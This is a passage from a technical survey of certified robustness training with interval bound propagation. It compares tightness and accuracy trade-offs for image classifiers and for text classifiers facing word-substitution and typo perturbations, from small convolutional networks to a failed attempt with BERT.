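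IBP's intervals are so wide in an untrained network that training on the full perturbation set from the start is unstable. Training therefore begins with a box of radius 0 and gradually widens it to the target radius ε. At the same time, it shifts from the ordinary loss to the certified one:

total loss = κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss,

where κ falls from 1 to 0. In the original method, this phase took hundreds of passes through the training data, according to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. The initial weights proposed by Shi and colleagues shortened it.

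Later researchers often dropped the gradual change in κ, which seems to have been a mistake. Kaulen and colleagues tuned κ together with the other settings on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They let every colour value change by up to ε = 2/255, two of its 255 steps. Their best networks were often trained with more weight on the ordinary loss than earlier networks had been. With plain IBP training, they reached 71.4 percent clean accuracy and 55.5 percent certified accuracy, up from the 66.8 and 52.9 percent that Shi and colleagues had reported.

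### Why the bounds tighten, and the price

IBP adds up the absolute weights of all the paths from an input to an output, even when the paths partly cancel. Suppose an input reaches an output of a linear network by two paths with weights 3 and −2. The weights sum to 1, but IBP uses 5. Changing them to 1 and 0 leaves the function and its ordinary loss the same but cuts the IBP radius to a fifth, which lowers the certified loss. Certified training therefore removes such cancellations.

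Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks. Under certain conditions, a small training step that reduces the extra loss caused by the box does not reduce tightness. The main condition is that changing the weights affects the IBP radius proportionally much more than the exact radius.

If training removed every cancellation, IBP would be exact. For two linear layers, this means that all paths between any given input and output have the same sign, as described earlier. This condition is very restrictive. A path's sign is the product of the signs of its two weights. If no weight is zero, the weights into and out of a single hidden neuron determine the sign of every input's effect on every output, and all other hidden neurons have to produce the same pattern of signs.

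With d inputs and d outputs, d input signs and d output signs determine the pattern. Flipping all 2d of these signs at once leaves the pattern unchanged, so only 2d − 1 of the pattern's d² signs can be chosen freely. At GPT-2 small's width of 768, that is 1,535 of 589,824 signs, or about 0.3 percent.

Under this rule, any two inputs must either push every output in the same direction as each other or push every output in opposite directions. An animal classifier could not have one feature that raises the scores for both "cat" and "dog" and another that raises "cat" and lowers "dog". The layer that turned x₁ and x₂ into their sum and difference breaks the rule in the same way. A network can avoid this restriction by setting some weights to zero so that different neurons serve different outputs, but each neuron then contributes to fewer outputs. The condition becomes stricter with more than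 two layers because more paths have to agree.

### Tightness and accuracy after training

Mao and colleagues measured this trade-off in a four-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10. The table lists the training methods in order of increasing tightness. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Training | Tightness, ε = 2/255 | Clean | Certified | Tightness, ε = 8/255 | Clean | Certified |
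|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Adversarial training leaves IBP's intervals about 1,000 times too wide at the smaller radius, while IBP training leaves them only about 1.25 times too wide. The other methods fall in between. COLT trains the network layer by layer, searching for harmful points inside zonotope bounds on the earlier layers' outputs. SABR searches for a harmful input, draws a smaller box around it and applies IBP only to that box. SABR's loss is not a true upper bound, but the certificates remain valid because a sound verifier checks the full perturbation set after training.

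*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) introduced IBP-R, which relies even less on IBP. It trains on attacks from a perturbation set at least 1.6 times as wide as the target set and adds a penalty for every ReLU whose input interval contains zero. The penalty is the area of the triangle between the ReLU and its linear upper bound, so it is zero when the ReLU stays on or off throughout the interval.

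Clean accuracy falls steadily as bounds get tighter, but certified accuracy does not consistently rise. At the smaller radius, the IBP-R network has the best certified accuracy, even though IBP's intervals for it are 30 times too wide. The networks with the tightest bounds have the highest certified accuracy only at the larger radius.

Mao and colleagues also found that tightness depends mainly on the size of the box used in training, not on the target radius. Shrinking SABR's box improved clean and certified accuracy until the box was 40 percent as wide as the full set. Certification therefore often does not require very tight bounds.

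However, this holds only if a stronger verifier is available, because exact branch-and-bound verifiers supply a sizeable part of the certificates for lightly constrained networks. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published versions of three methods at ε = 2/255 and certified them with CROWN alone, without branch and bound. IBP, the oldest of the three, had the highest certified accuracy at 53.2 percent, followed by MTL-IBP, which mixes the IBP loss with an adversarial one, at 50.1 percent and SABR at 46.3 percent. The original publications had used branch and bound and reported 63.2 percent for MTL-IBP and 62.8 percent for SABR.

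Complete verification also takes a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues used 1,585 hours on their best SABR networks for this one setting, although 227 hours would have been enough to find the same best trade-offs. Complete verifiers can't handle deep transformers, so the networks themselves would need tight bounds, which would reduce their clean accuracy.

### Why width helps more than depth

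Mao and colleagues used IBP to train CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers at ε = 2/255. They measured the share of training images that IBP could certify, which shows how well a network can fit the data while keeping its bounds tight. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though a deeper network should in theory be able to fit its training data better.

In trained networks, tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose again, while accuracy dropped. An untrained network's tightness falls exponentially with depth, so a deeper network needs stronger constraints on its weights to keep the certified loss low. Beyond seven layers, these constraints apparently reduce accuracy more than the extra layers improve it. Measuring only the tightness of a trained network's bounds would therefore miss this loss of accuracy.

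Mao and colleagues trained seven-layer networks at 0.5 to 16 times the usual width. Accuracy rose with each increase in width, though by smaller and smaller amounts, while tightness fell slowly. Initial tightness falls only with the square root of the width, so widening a network requires less correction than deepening it.

Narrow layers also loosen the bounds. Suppose the data varies in k independent directions within a much larger input space. A linear layer with k neurons can store each point without loss, and a second layer can restore it, but the box around the point gets larger. For randomly oriented data, the radius of the exact box around the restored point grows in proportion to √k, while the radius of the IBP box grows in proportion to k. At k = 100, these radii are about 8 and 64 times the original. A layer as wide as the input can copy each coordinate, which leaves the box unchanged.

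Doubling the width changed certified accuracy on test images only slightly. At ε = 2/255, accuracy rose by 0.3 points for IBP, 0.4 for SABR and 1.2 for IBP-R. At 8/255, it rose by 0.8 points for SABR but fell by 0.2 for IBP.

Kaulen and colleagues compared networks with five, seven and nine layers on test images and also found that a wide seven-layer network gave very strong results. The other networks they name among the best trade-offs have five or seven layers. They limited verification to 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks.

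### The paradox of tighter bounds

Training with CROWN or zonotopes usually works worse than training with IBP, even though their bounds are much tighter on ordinary networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) showed this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They trained the same three-layer network on handwritten digits with five relaxations, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle column shows how much each relaxation can certify on an ordinary network, measured as the area under the curve of certified share against radius.

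| Relaxation | Strength on an ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the intermediate intervals and CROWN for the final bound. hBox tracks dependence exactly through affine layers but treats any ReLU whose input could be positive or negative as IBP does. It is therefore never looser than IBP, and for any given weights it certifies every input that IBP certifies. The best weights for hBox must then be at least as good as the best for IBP. Training with hBox still gave a worse result than training with IBP, so the training algorithm must have failed to find those weights.

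Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure to two properties of the loss. One is that the loss can jump when a weight changes slightly. Suppose the margin is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest margin is 1, and IBP gives exactly that bound. CROWN also gives 1 when w is at most 0. When w rises above 0, the usual rule switches the slope of the lower line from 0 to 1, and the bound drops to w. Just above the jump, following the gradient increases w, although reducing w very slightly would restore the bound of 1.

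The other property is sensitivity, which describes how the bounds respond to changes in the network's weights. When the first layer's weights shift in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds change along straight segments, while CROWN's change as ratios of polynomials, which can have many peaks and valleys where training gets stuck. The largest possible degree of these polynomials is multiplied by 3M for each extra layer of M neurons. For five layers of 100 neurons, the limit is 5.4 billion. The actual degree may be lower, but this growth suggests that tight relaxations become harder to train with as networks get deeper. Jovanović and colleagues tried many modified relaxations, but removing one flaw often introduced another, and none beat IBP.

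A later approach keeps the relaxation unchanged but smooths the loss. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps and flattens poor local optima. With a small five-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy was 45.4 percent for IBP, 53.2 percent for CROWN and 54.9 percent for CROWN with smoothing. CROWN beat IBP even without smoothing, so the paradox does not hold in every setting.

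A wider five-layer network with 1.25 million parameters reached 59.3 percent with smoothing, compared with 56.0 percent for a seven-layer IBP network with 17 million parameters. But training with CROWN takes so much computation that Balauca and colleagues could not apply their method to the seven-layer network. At ε = 8/255, their smoothed version of CROWN also did worse than ordinary IBP training on a three-layer network, reaching 22.2 percent compared with 25.7 percent.

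### The best results so far

The highest certified accuracies come from methods that combine IBP with adversarial training. One of the newest of these methods is AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. AD-CERT first trains a teacher network adversarially. A student network with the same design then learns to match the teacher's class probabilities even when an attack alters the student's input, while an IBP loss keeps the student's bounds tight. CC-DIST also uses a teacher, but its student imitates the teacher's internal features.

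The table shows results for seven-layer networks on CIFAR-10. Kaulen and colleagues found the settings in the first three rows, and Melis and colleagues report the figures in the other two.

| Method | Clean, ε = 2/255 | Certified | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.4% | 55.5% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |
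| CC-DIST | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |

At the smaller radius, the teacher in AD-CERT had 88.7 percent clean accuracy and 72.4 percent accuracy under attack, but Melis and colleagues could not certify any of the first ten images they tried, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The student, which had certified training, had 68.4 percent accuracy under attack and 65.1 percent certified accuracy. Certified training therefore narrowed the range in which robust accuracy could lie from as much as 72 points to about 3. It also lowered clean accuracy by 9 points at this radius and by 20 points at the larger one.

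Progress has almost stopped at the larger radius, where well-tuned plain IBP is within half a percentage point of AD-CERT. SortNet, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, reaches a higher certified accuracy there, 40.4 percent, but only 56.9 percent at the smaller radius. Many published figures are also somewhat too high because researchers commonly choose their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for their main results to make them comparable with earlier work. When they chose settings on separate images instead, the results were almost always worse.

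### What certifiable networks can represent

Ordinary networks classify more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about 30 points above the best certified accuracy. Interval arithmetic itself could account for part of this gap, if no network with tight interval bounds can compute the function needed.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that a ReLU network can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region with tight IBP bounds. For any tolerance δ, some network has bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every input box. The proof cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps placed on a grid. Clipping keeps the error in each slice below the slice's height, and only four slices can add to the error at once.

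A simple example shows why the choice of network matters. Take a function that is 1 for negative x, falls to 0 between x = 0 and x = 1, and then stays at 0. Both of these networks compute it:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) and 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

For x between 0 and 2, IBP gives the exact range of 0 to 1 for the first network and −1 to 2 for the second. The first network's second ReLU cuts off impossible values.

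*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to a broader class of activation functions. Neither result provides a practical way to build the network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so with ten grid points in each direction, the grid would contain 10^3,072 points. Converting an arbitrary network into a form that IBP can certify is also NP-hard.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a limit on interval bound propagation (IBP) using three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The middle point is in a different class from the other two, and each point must be robust up to a distance of 1. No ReLU network of any size allows IBP to certify every interval inside the three resulting regions.

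The two theorems are compatible because they have different requirements. The three regions touch at −1 and 1, where the score must be exactly zero. Mirman and colleagues require a proof for intervals arbitrarily close to these borders, where the score is almost zero and even a tiny error makes the proof fail. Baader and colleagues allow an error of δ, so their theorem does not guarantee certification where the score is within δ of zero. If the regions extend only 0.9 from each point, a function can equal 1 or −1 throughout each region and change sign in the gaps. Their theorem with δ = 0.5 then gives a network that certifies all three regions. The impossibility theorem therefore cannot explain the whole accuracy gap unless regions of different classes often touch in real data.

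Mirman and colleagues also prove that, even when there are gaps, no network with one hidden layer can be certified robust on nine points spaced 2 apart with alternating classes and a radius of 0.5, although such a network can classify them robustly. Deeper networks can be certified on these points, by the theorem of Baader and colleagues. Some depth therefore helps certification in principle, and the drop in accuracy beyond seven layers seems to come from the difficulty of training rather than from a lack of suitable networks.

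### From images to text

All of these measurements come from image classifiers with at most 13 layers and no attention. The certified loss should also work for text, because it needs only a margin lower bound that gradient descent can improve. IBP provides one for boxes around word vectors and for attention. But *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, notes that until recently such bounds covered few kinds of network.

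The sign condition should apply to the feed-forward parts of a transformer, but residual connections make it stricter. A residual connection adds a path of weight 1 from each coordinate to itself, so every other path from that coordinate to itself must also be positive. A layer with exact bounds could then never subtract part of a coordinate from itself.

Matching the signs of fixed weights is not enough to keep IBP's bounds tight in attention, because attention multiplies values that vary together, and IBP can overestimate the range of their product whatever those signs are. Training would have to narrow the ranges of these values or make the output depend less on them, and the image experiments do not show how much that would reduce accuracy.

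The best depth of seven layers is specific to one kind of image network. But the feed-forward parts of a twelve-layer transformer alone contain 24 weight matrices in sequence, so depth should put at least as much pressure on the weights there. Pretrained language models have a further problem, because no one optimized their weights for tight bounds. The AD-CERT teacher shows that even a network trained to resist attacks can be almost impossible to certify. A certifiable student could perhaps learn from a pretrained language model in the same way, but the student's weights would still have to satisfy the IBP loss.

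## Certified and clean accuracy in interval-trained text classifiers

Most of the reliable figures for certified training on text come from small networks. In 2019, Jia and colleagues trained five classifiers using interval bounds. The best one provably classified about three quarters of film reviews correctly under every combination of allowed synonyms, but it lost eight points of clean accuracy. Later work extended the method to a one-layer transformer, but an attempt with twelve-layer BERT gave no usable result.

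### The networks and their training

Three of the networks classify IMDB reviews as positive or negative. The simplest averages the word vectors and passes the average through two layers. The other two first run a convolutional network and a bidirectional LSTM, respectively, over the word vectors, then average the outputs and also pass the average through two layers.

The other two networks classify sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the network predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. One network sums the word vectors of each sentence and feeds both sums into three layers. The other uses attention to relate the words of the two sentences before summing. An attacker can change words only in the hypothesis.

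Jia and colleagues apply the language model filter described earlier only at test time, so the networks train against a larger set of word substitutions than the one they are certified on. Part of the accuracy they lose may therefore come from training against substitutions that the filter removes before certification.

Words outside the 50,000-word synonym list have no substitutes, so a network could reach high certified accuracy by relying on them alone. Jia and colleagues do not consider this a valid way to become robust, so they delete these words from the reviews. But they keep the words on the list, and at least 24,389 of those have no substitutes either. The networks may still gain some certified accuracy by relying on these remaining words, and the paper does not measure how much.

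As in image training, the boxes start at zero width and grow to full size. When training began with full-size boxes instead, certified accuracy on held-out reviews fell from 68.8 to 46.6 percent for the network that averages word vectors and from 62.5 to 43.7 percent for the LSTM. It fell less for the convolutional network, from 72.5 to 67.6 percent. Each pass through the data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

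### What the small gap proves

The table shows accuracy under the genetic attack and certified accuracy, for 1,000 IMDB reviews and the whole SNLI test set.

| Task and network | Ordinary training, attack | Ordinary training, certified | Certified training, attack | Certified training, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged vectors | 9.6% | 0.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9% | 0.1% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
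| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, summed vectors | 40.5% | 2.3% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3% | 1.4% | 73.7% | 72.4% |

The convolutional network's robust accuracy must lie between 74.2 and 75.0 percent. The network misclassified 250 of the 1,000 reviews, either as written or after the attack reworded them. Interval bound propagation (IBP) proved 742 others safe. Only eight reviews remain undecided, so even an exact verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

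The rest of the loss was already present in the trained network. Clean accuracy was 89 percent with ordinary training and 81 percent with certified training. About six more points were lost on reviews that the network classified correctly until the attack reworded them. These are real errors, and tighter bounds at test time would not remove them. On SNLI, certified training lowered the clean accuracy of the network with summed vectors from 83 to 79 percent, the attack lowered accuracy by another four points, and loose bounds accounted for at most 2.3 points.

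Loose bounds may still be the underlying cause, because training for tight intervals rules out many networks that might be more accurate or more robust. The small gap applies only to the network that training produced, so it isn't evidence about the networks ruled out.

After certified training, most of the errors that an attack still causes are on reviews the network had classified with low confidence. Jia and colleagues looked at held-out reviews that the convolutional network classified correctly until the attack changed them. The network had given the correct class a probability above 70 percent in only 14 percent of these cases after certified training, compared with 92 percent after ordinary training. Against the certifiably trained network, the attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed, whereas against the ordinary network it often succeeded by combining many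 swaps, 15 in one review.

Computing time was no obstacle at this size. Certifying 1,000 reviews with the convolutional network took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours.

### Drawing the box after a learned layer

These results depend on where the first box is drawn. Jia and colleagues pass fixed, pretrained 300-dimensional word vectors through one learned layer with a ReLU, and only then draw a box around the outputs for a word and its substitutes.

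Suppose three synonyms have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them runs from 0 to 2 in both directions, so it also contains the point (2, 0), which matches none of them. A layer that computes the sum and the difference of the two coordinates turns the vectors into (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0). The difference is 0 for every synonym, but IBP draws the box before applying the layer and therefore lets the difference range from −2 to 2.

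Without this step, training failed. With boxes around the pretrained vectors, or around the inputs to the learned layer, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2 percent certified accuracy on held-out reviews, where guessing gives about 50 percent.

Certified training also makes the layer shrink the boxes. Relative to the normal spread of each coordinate, the layer narrowed the boxes for 78.2 percent of the words that have substitutes after certified training, compared with 54.5 percent after ordinary training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) pursue the same idea in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, using a training loss that pulls the vectors of synonyms together.

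The learned layer adds depth without adding looseness, because a program can compute its output for each of the nine or fewer options separately. This would also work for several layers if each handled one word at a time. It stops working once a network combines words, because the number of combinations then multiplies. A transformer combines words in its first attention layer, so only the steps before it could benefit.

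### Underfitting

A network that is too rigid performs poorly even on its training examples. After certified training, the convolutional network correctly classified only 86 percent of its unaltered training reviews. The ordinary network scored higher on reviews it had never seen. Adding layers or widening them did not solve the problem, though Jia and colleagues give no figures for the larger networks.

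They suggest that the many possible rewordings act like noise in the training data, but they also note that a large enough network should be able to fit noisy data. Better optimization or tighter bounds might therefore help. The image experiments described earlier support this second explanation, because their fit to the training data also stopped improving beyond a certain depth.

The weight on the certified loss controls how much clean accuracy is lost. Jia and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 1 for the convolutional network and found that they could get much higher accuracy under attack by giving up some clean accuracy. Training instead on random rewordings, up to 64 per review, never produced comparable accuracy under attack.

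### Robustness without a proof

Any robust training might reduce clean accuracy, with or without a proof. Comparing IBP with adversarial training can help separate this general loss from the loss due to certification. Bouri and Saoud report results for both on IMDB and on Yahoo Answers, where a classifier assigns questions to one of ten topics. The adversarial method, ASCC, searches for the most harmful mixture of the vectors of a word and its synonyms, then trains on that mixture. The last two columns give accuracy under the particle swarm attack.

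| Dataset and network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, ASCC | Clean, IBP | Attack, ASCC | Attack, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 89.7% | 84.8% | 81.7% | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.1% | 84.3% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 67.6% |
| Yahoo, convolutional | 72.6% | 69.0% | 63.1% | 58.5% | 54.8% |
| Yahoo, LSTM | 74.7% | 70.7% | 54.3% | 61.9% | 47.0% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 4 or 5 points in every row, and IBP lowers it by 8 to 20. For the convolutional network on IMDB, IBP loses three more points than adversarial training, but accuracy under attack is slightly better and the network's robustness can potentially be proved. In the other three rows, the IBP network is less accurate than the adversarially trained one, both on ordinary texts and under attack. Its one advantage is that IBP can certify it, although Bouri and Saoud do not report how many texts it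 certifies.

The comparison probably makes adversarial training look somewhat better than it is, since a stronger search might find more errors in the ASCC networks. Still, the 15-point difference for the Yahoo LSTM is large, and the clean accuracies do not depend on the attack.

The LSTM loses more accuracy than the convolutional network on both datasets. This is consistent with IBP losing precision at every word an LSTM processes, as described earlier. The LSTM also takes longer to train. One pass through IMDB took almost five minutes with IBP, compared with five seconds for the convolutional network.

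IBP does sometimes work on long chains, however. Jia and colleagues built an artificial task in which an LSTM reads 3 to 10 words and decides whether the first and last are the same. Every word in between could change to any other word in the vocabulary. After certified training, IBP proved that the LSTM answered correctly on all 1,000 test sequences, whatever the substitutions. The network had learned to keep the first word in its state regardless of what followed. It could discard the altered words because they were irrelevant to the answer, but in a film review almost any word may matter. Training also got stuck unless it began with 50 passes on the ordinary loss alone, before the boxes started to grow.

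### A transformer with one layer

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduces a program that automatically derives linear bounds for almost any network. Xu and colleagues used it to apply certified training to a transformer, which they compared with a bidirectional LSTM on SST-2, the two-class version of the SST film-review sentences, with texts cut off at 32 tokens. Both networks have one layer of width 64, and the transformer has four attention heads. As in the verification work described earlier, they removed the division from the transformer's normalization.

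The synonym lists follow those of Jia and colleagues, but at most six words can change at once. IBP cannot use this limit because its boxes let every word vary. Linear bounds can use it because each bound is a sum with one term per word, so the worst case is the six swaps that lower the sum most.

The main method extends CROWN-IBP, which uses linear bounds only for the final output, and gradually shifts to pure IBP during training. The table gives averages over five runs for the networks with certified training and the best result from any of the bounds for the ordinary networks.

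| Network | Training | Clean | Certified, one swap | Certified, six swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Ordinary | 84.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| LSTM | Certified | 79.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Transformer | Ordinary | 82.0% | 65.0% | 38.7% |
| Transformer | Certified | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

When neither network had special training, linear bounds certified a useful share of sentences for the transformer and none for the LSTM. The LSTM was more accurate, so it had probably learned the task at least as well. A likely reason for the difference is that the LSTM takes up to 32 steps to read a sentence, while this transformer takes one.

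Certified training removed the accuracy difference between the transformer and the LSTM, leaving them within a point of each other on both clean and certified accuracy. That gap is smaller than the variation between LSTM runs, which was about 1.4 points. The transformer lost 3.5 points of clean accuracy and the LSTM lost 5.5. The transformer's certified accuracy was only 1.1 points below its clean accuracy, so loose bounds and real fragility can each lower certified accuracy by at most that much at test time.

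Tighter bounds at the output helped only a little. With pure IBP, the transformer reached 78.4 percent clean accuracy and 76.6 percent certified accuracy against any number of swaps.

Protecting against fewer swaps did not save much clean accuracy either. When Xu and colleagues kept the linear bounds throughout training and allowed only one swap, the transformer's clean accuracy was 79.2 percent, recovering less than one of the 3.5 points it had lost. Its certified accuracy was 77.0 percent for one swap and 73.9 percent for six. This fits the pattern in the film reviews, where the remaining errors needed only a couple of changed words. The loss in clean accuracy seems to come mostly from making the network certifiable at all, and less from the number of words that can change.

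### The attempt with BERT

In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) adapted IBP to BERT-base, which has twelve layers and a width of 768, and tested it on IMDB and Yelp reviews. Their results table lists "N.A." for IBP on both datasets. They explain that interval bounds grow exponentially with depth and eventually become too loose to use.

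Zhao and colleagues report that the training failed on BERT, but they give no certified accuracy for BERT with one, two or six layers, so one cannot tell at what depth the bounds stopped being useful or how quickly they got worse. Their explanation is consistent with the theory and with the certified radii of small transformers, but the experiment does not separate it from other possible causes. BERT is twelve times as wide as the transformer that Xu and colleagues trained, as well as twelve times as deep. It also keeps the division in its normalization, which made bounds hundreds of times looser in a one-layer model, and its pretraining did not optimize for tight intervals.

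In the same paper, an ordinary BERT classifier had more than 92 percent clean accuracy on IMDB, but a word substitution attack reduced its accuracy to 5.7 percent, so BERT would be worth certifying. The convolutional network that Jia and colleagues certified had 81 percent clean accuracy, 11 points lower than BERT.

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report certified training through all the layers of a pretrained transformer. The growth bounds described earlier, from Bouri and Saoud and from Bouri and colleagues, do not cover BERT's own layers. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Rocamora (2025) trains convolutional classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, measuring the distance between two texts as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other.

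Researchers who want certificates for larger models use sampling instead. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) describe their certificates for BERT in *SAFER* as the first with practically meaningful accuracy, and *CluCERT* uses sampling to certify large language models. Zhao and colleagues also used sampling for BERT and kept IBP only for a shallow network in front of it.

### The results side by side

The table lists the main results of certified training on text. The layer counts leave out the learned layer for single words. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

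| Classifier | Depth | Texts and allowed swaps | Clean, ordinary | Clean, certified training | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Jia and colleagues | Convolution and 2 layers | IMDB, all words | 89% | 81% | 74.2% |
| LSTM, Jia and colleagues | LSTM and 2 layers | IMDB, all words | – | – | 63.0% |
| Summed vectors, Jia and colleagues | 3 layers | SNLI, all words of the hypothesis | 83% | 79% | 72.7% |
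| LSTM, Xu and colleagues | 1 LSTM layer | SST-2, up to 6 words | 84.9% | 79.4% | 76.6% |
| Transformer, Xu and colleagues | 1 transformer layer | SST-2, up to 6 words | 82.0% | 78.5% | 77.4% |
| Convolutional, Zhao and colleagues | Shallow | IMDB, all words, no language model filter | – | – | 68.6% |
| BERT, Zhao and colleagues | 12 transformer layers | IMDB, all words, no language model filter | Above 92% | – | No result |

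The two networks of Xu and colleagues can be compared directly because they use the same data, synonym lists and length limit. The two IMDB networks of Jia and colleagues can also be compared directly, and the LSTM's certified accuracy is 11 points lower than the other network's.

The two convolutional networks on IMDB look similar, but Zhao and colleagues' certificates have to cover more texts because they use the same synonym table as Jia and colleagues and do not filter out unlikely substitutes. This probably explains part of the difference between their certified accuracy (68.6 percent) and Jia and colleagues' (74.2 percent). Their network had 74.8 percent accuracy under attack, six points above its certified accuracy, so the very small gap between these measures that Jia and colleagues found does not appear in every network of this kind.

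The transformer's 77.4 percent does not show that transformers are easier to certify than convolutional networks, because its sentences have at most 32 tokens, while IMDB reviews can have hundreds of words, nearly all of which may give an attacker a way to change the answer. SNLI also has three classes instead of two, and its premise stays fixed.

No two rows of the table differ only in depth. Certified training worked well on a one-layer transformer and failed on a twelve-layer one, and the published results include no transformers of intermediate depth.

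## Longer texts, larger edits and harder tasks

A certificate can fail on a shallow network too if the task is hard enough. Write m for the margin on the original text, c for the most that the allowed changes can lower it, and e for the looseness of the bound. The proof succeeds if

m > c + e

for every rival class. Allowing more edits raises c, and usually e as well. Finer distinctions between classes reduce m, and every additional class is one more rival to rule out. In generated text, the inequality has to hold again at each token. Longer texts can make certification harder or easier, depending on how the network combines the words.

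### Limiting the number of edits

The boxes that Jia and colleagues used for interval bound propagation (IBP) let every word change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) instead allowed at most δ substitutions in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. The substitutions were either synonyms or typos that replace a character with one from a neighbouring key.

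Even this smaller set grows quickly as more edits are allowed. In the SST film-review sentences, the largest perturbation set has 206 variants for one typo, 21,116 for up to two and 1,436,026 for up to three. The corresponding figures for synonyms are 49, 674 and 5,136.

Huang and colleagues cover such a set without listing every text in it. They treat each single substitution as a shift d of the text's vectors. Two substitutions at different positions shift the text x by d₁ + d₂. This is the average of 2d₁ and 2d₂, so the altered text lies halfway between x + 2d₁ and x + 2d₂. In general, they multiply each single shift by δ and use the resulting points, together with the original text, as the corners of a shape they call a simplex. The simplex contains every text with up to δ substitutions. For any δ, it has one corner per single substitution plus one for the original text.

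The stretched corners do not correspond to real texts, so the simplex can be loose. Suppose three words can lower a neuron's value by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and only two of them may change. The true worst case is a drop of 0.7, but the simplex gives 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, which is looser than the 0.8 from letting all three words change. If 20 words can each lower the value by 0.1 and still only two may change, the simplex gives the exact answer of 0.2, while letting every word change gives 2.0. The simplex works best when many small changes are possible but only a few may occur together. The linear bounds of Xu and colleagues, described earlier, avoid the stretching by adding up the largest separate effects.

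The verifier passes each corner through the first layer, takes the lowest and highest value of every neuron, and then continues with ordinary IBP. As Rocamora points out, Huang and colleagues compute these first intervals after pooling, when the network has already combined all positions, so the intervals preserve the limit on edits. But this requires one pass through the first layers for every possible single edit, which can mean tens of thousands of passes for long texts and large alphabets.

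Huang and colleagues trained shallow convolutional networks on SST and on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. They also tested every variant by brute force, so the last column of the table shows exact robust accuracy rather than a bound.

| Data and edits | Training | Clean | Under attack | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, up to 3 typos | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
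| SST, up to 3 typos | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST, up to 3 typos | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, up to 2 typos | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| AG News, up to 2 typos | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
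| AG News, up to 2 typos | IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

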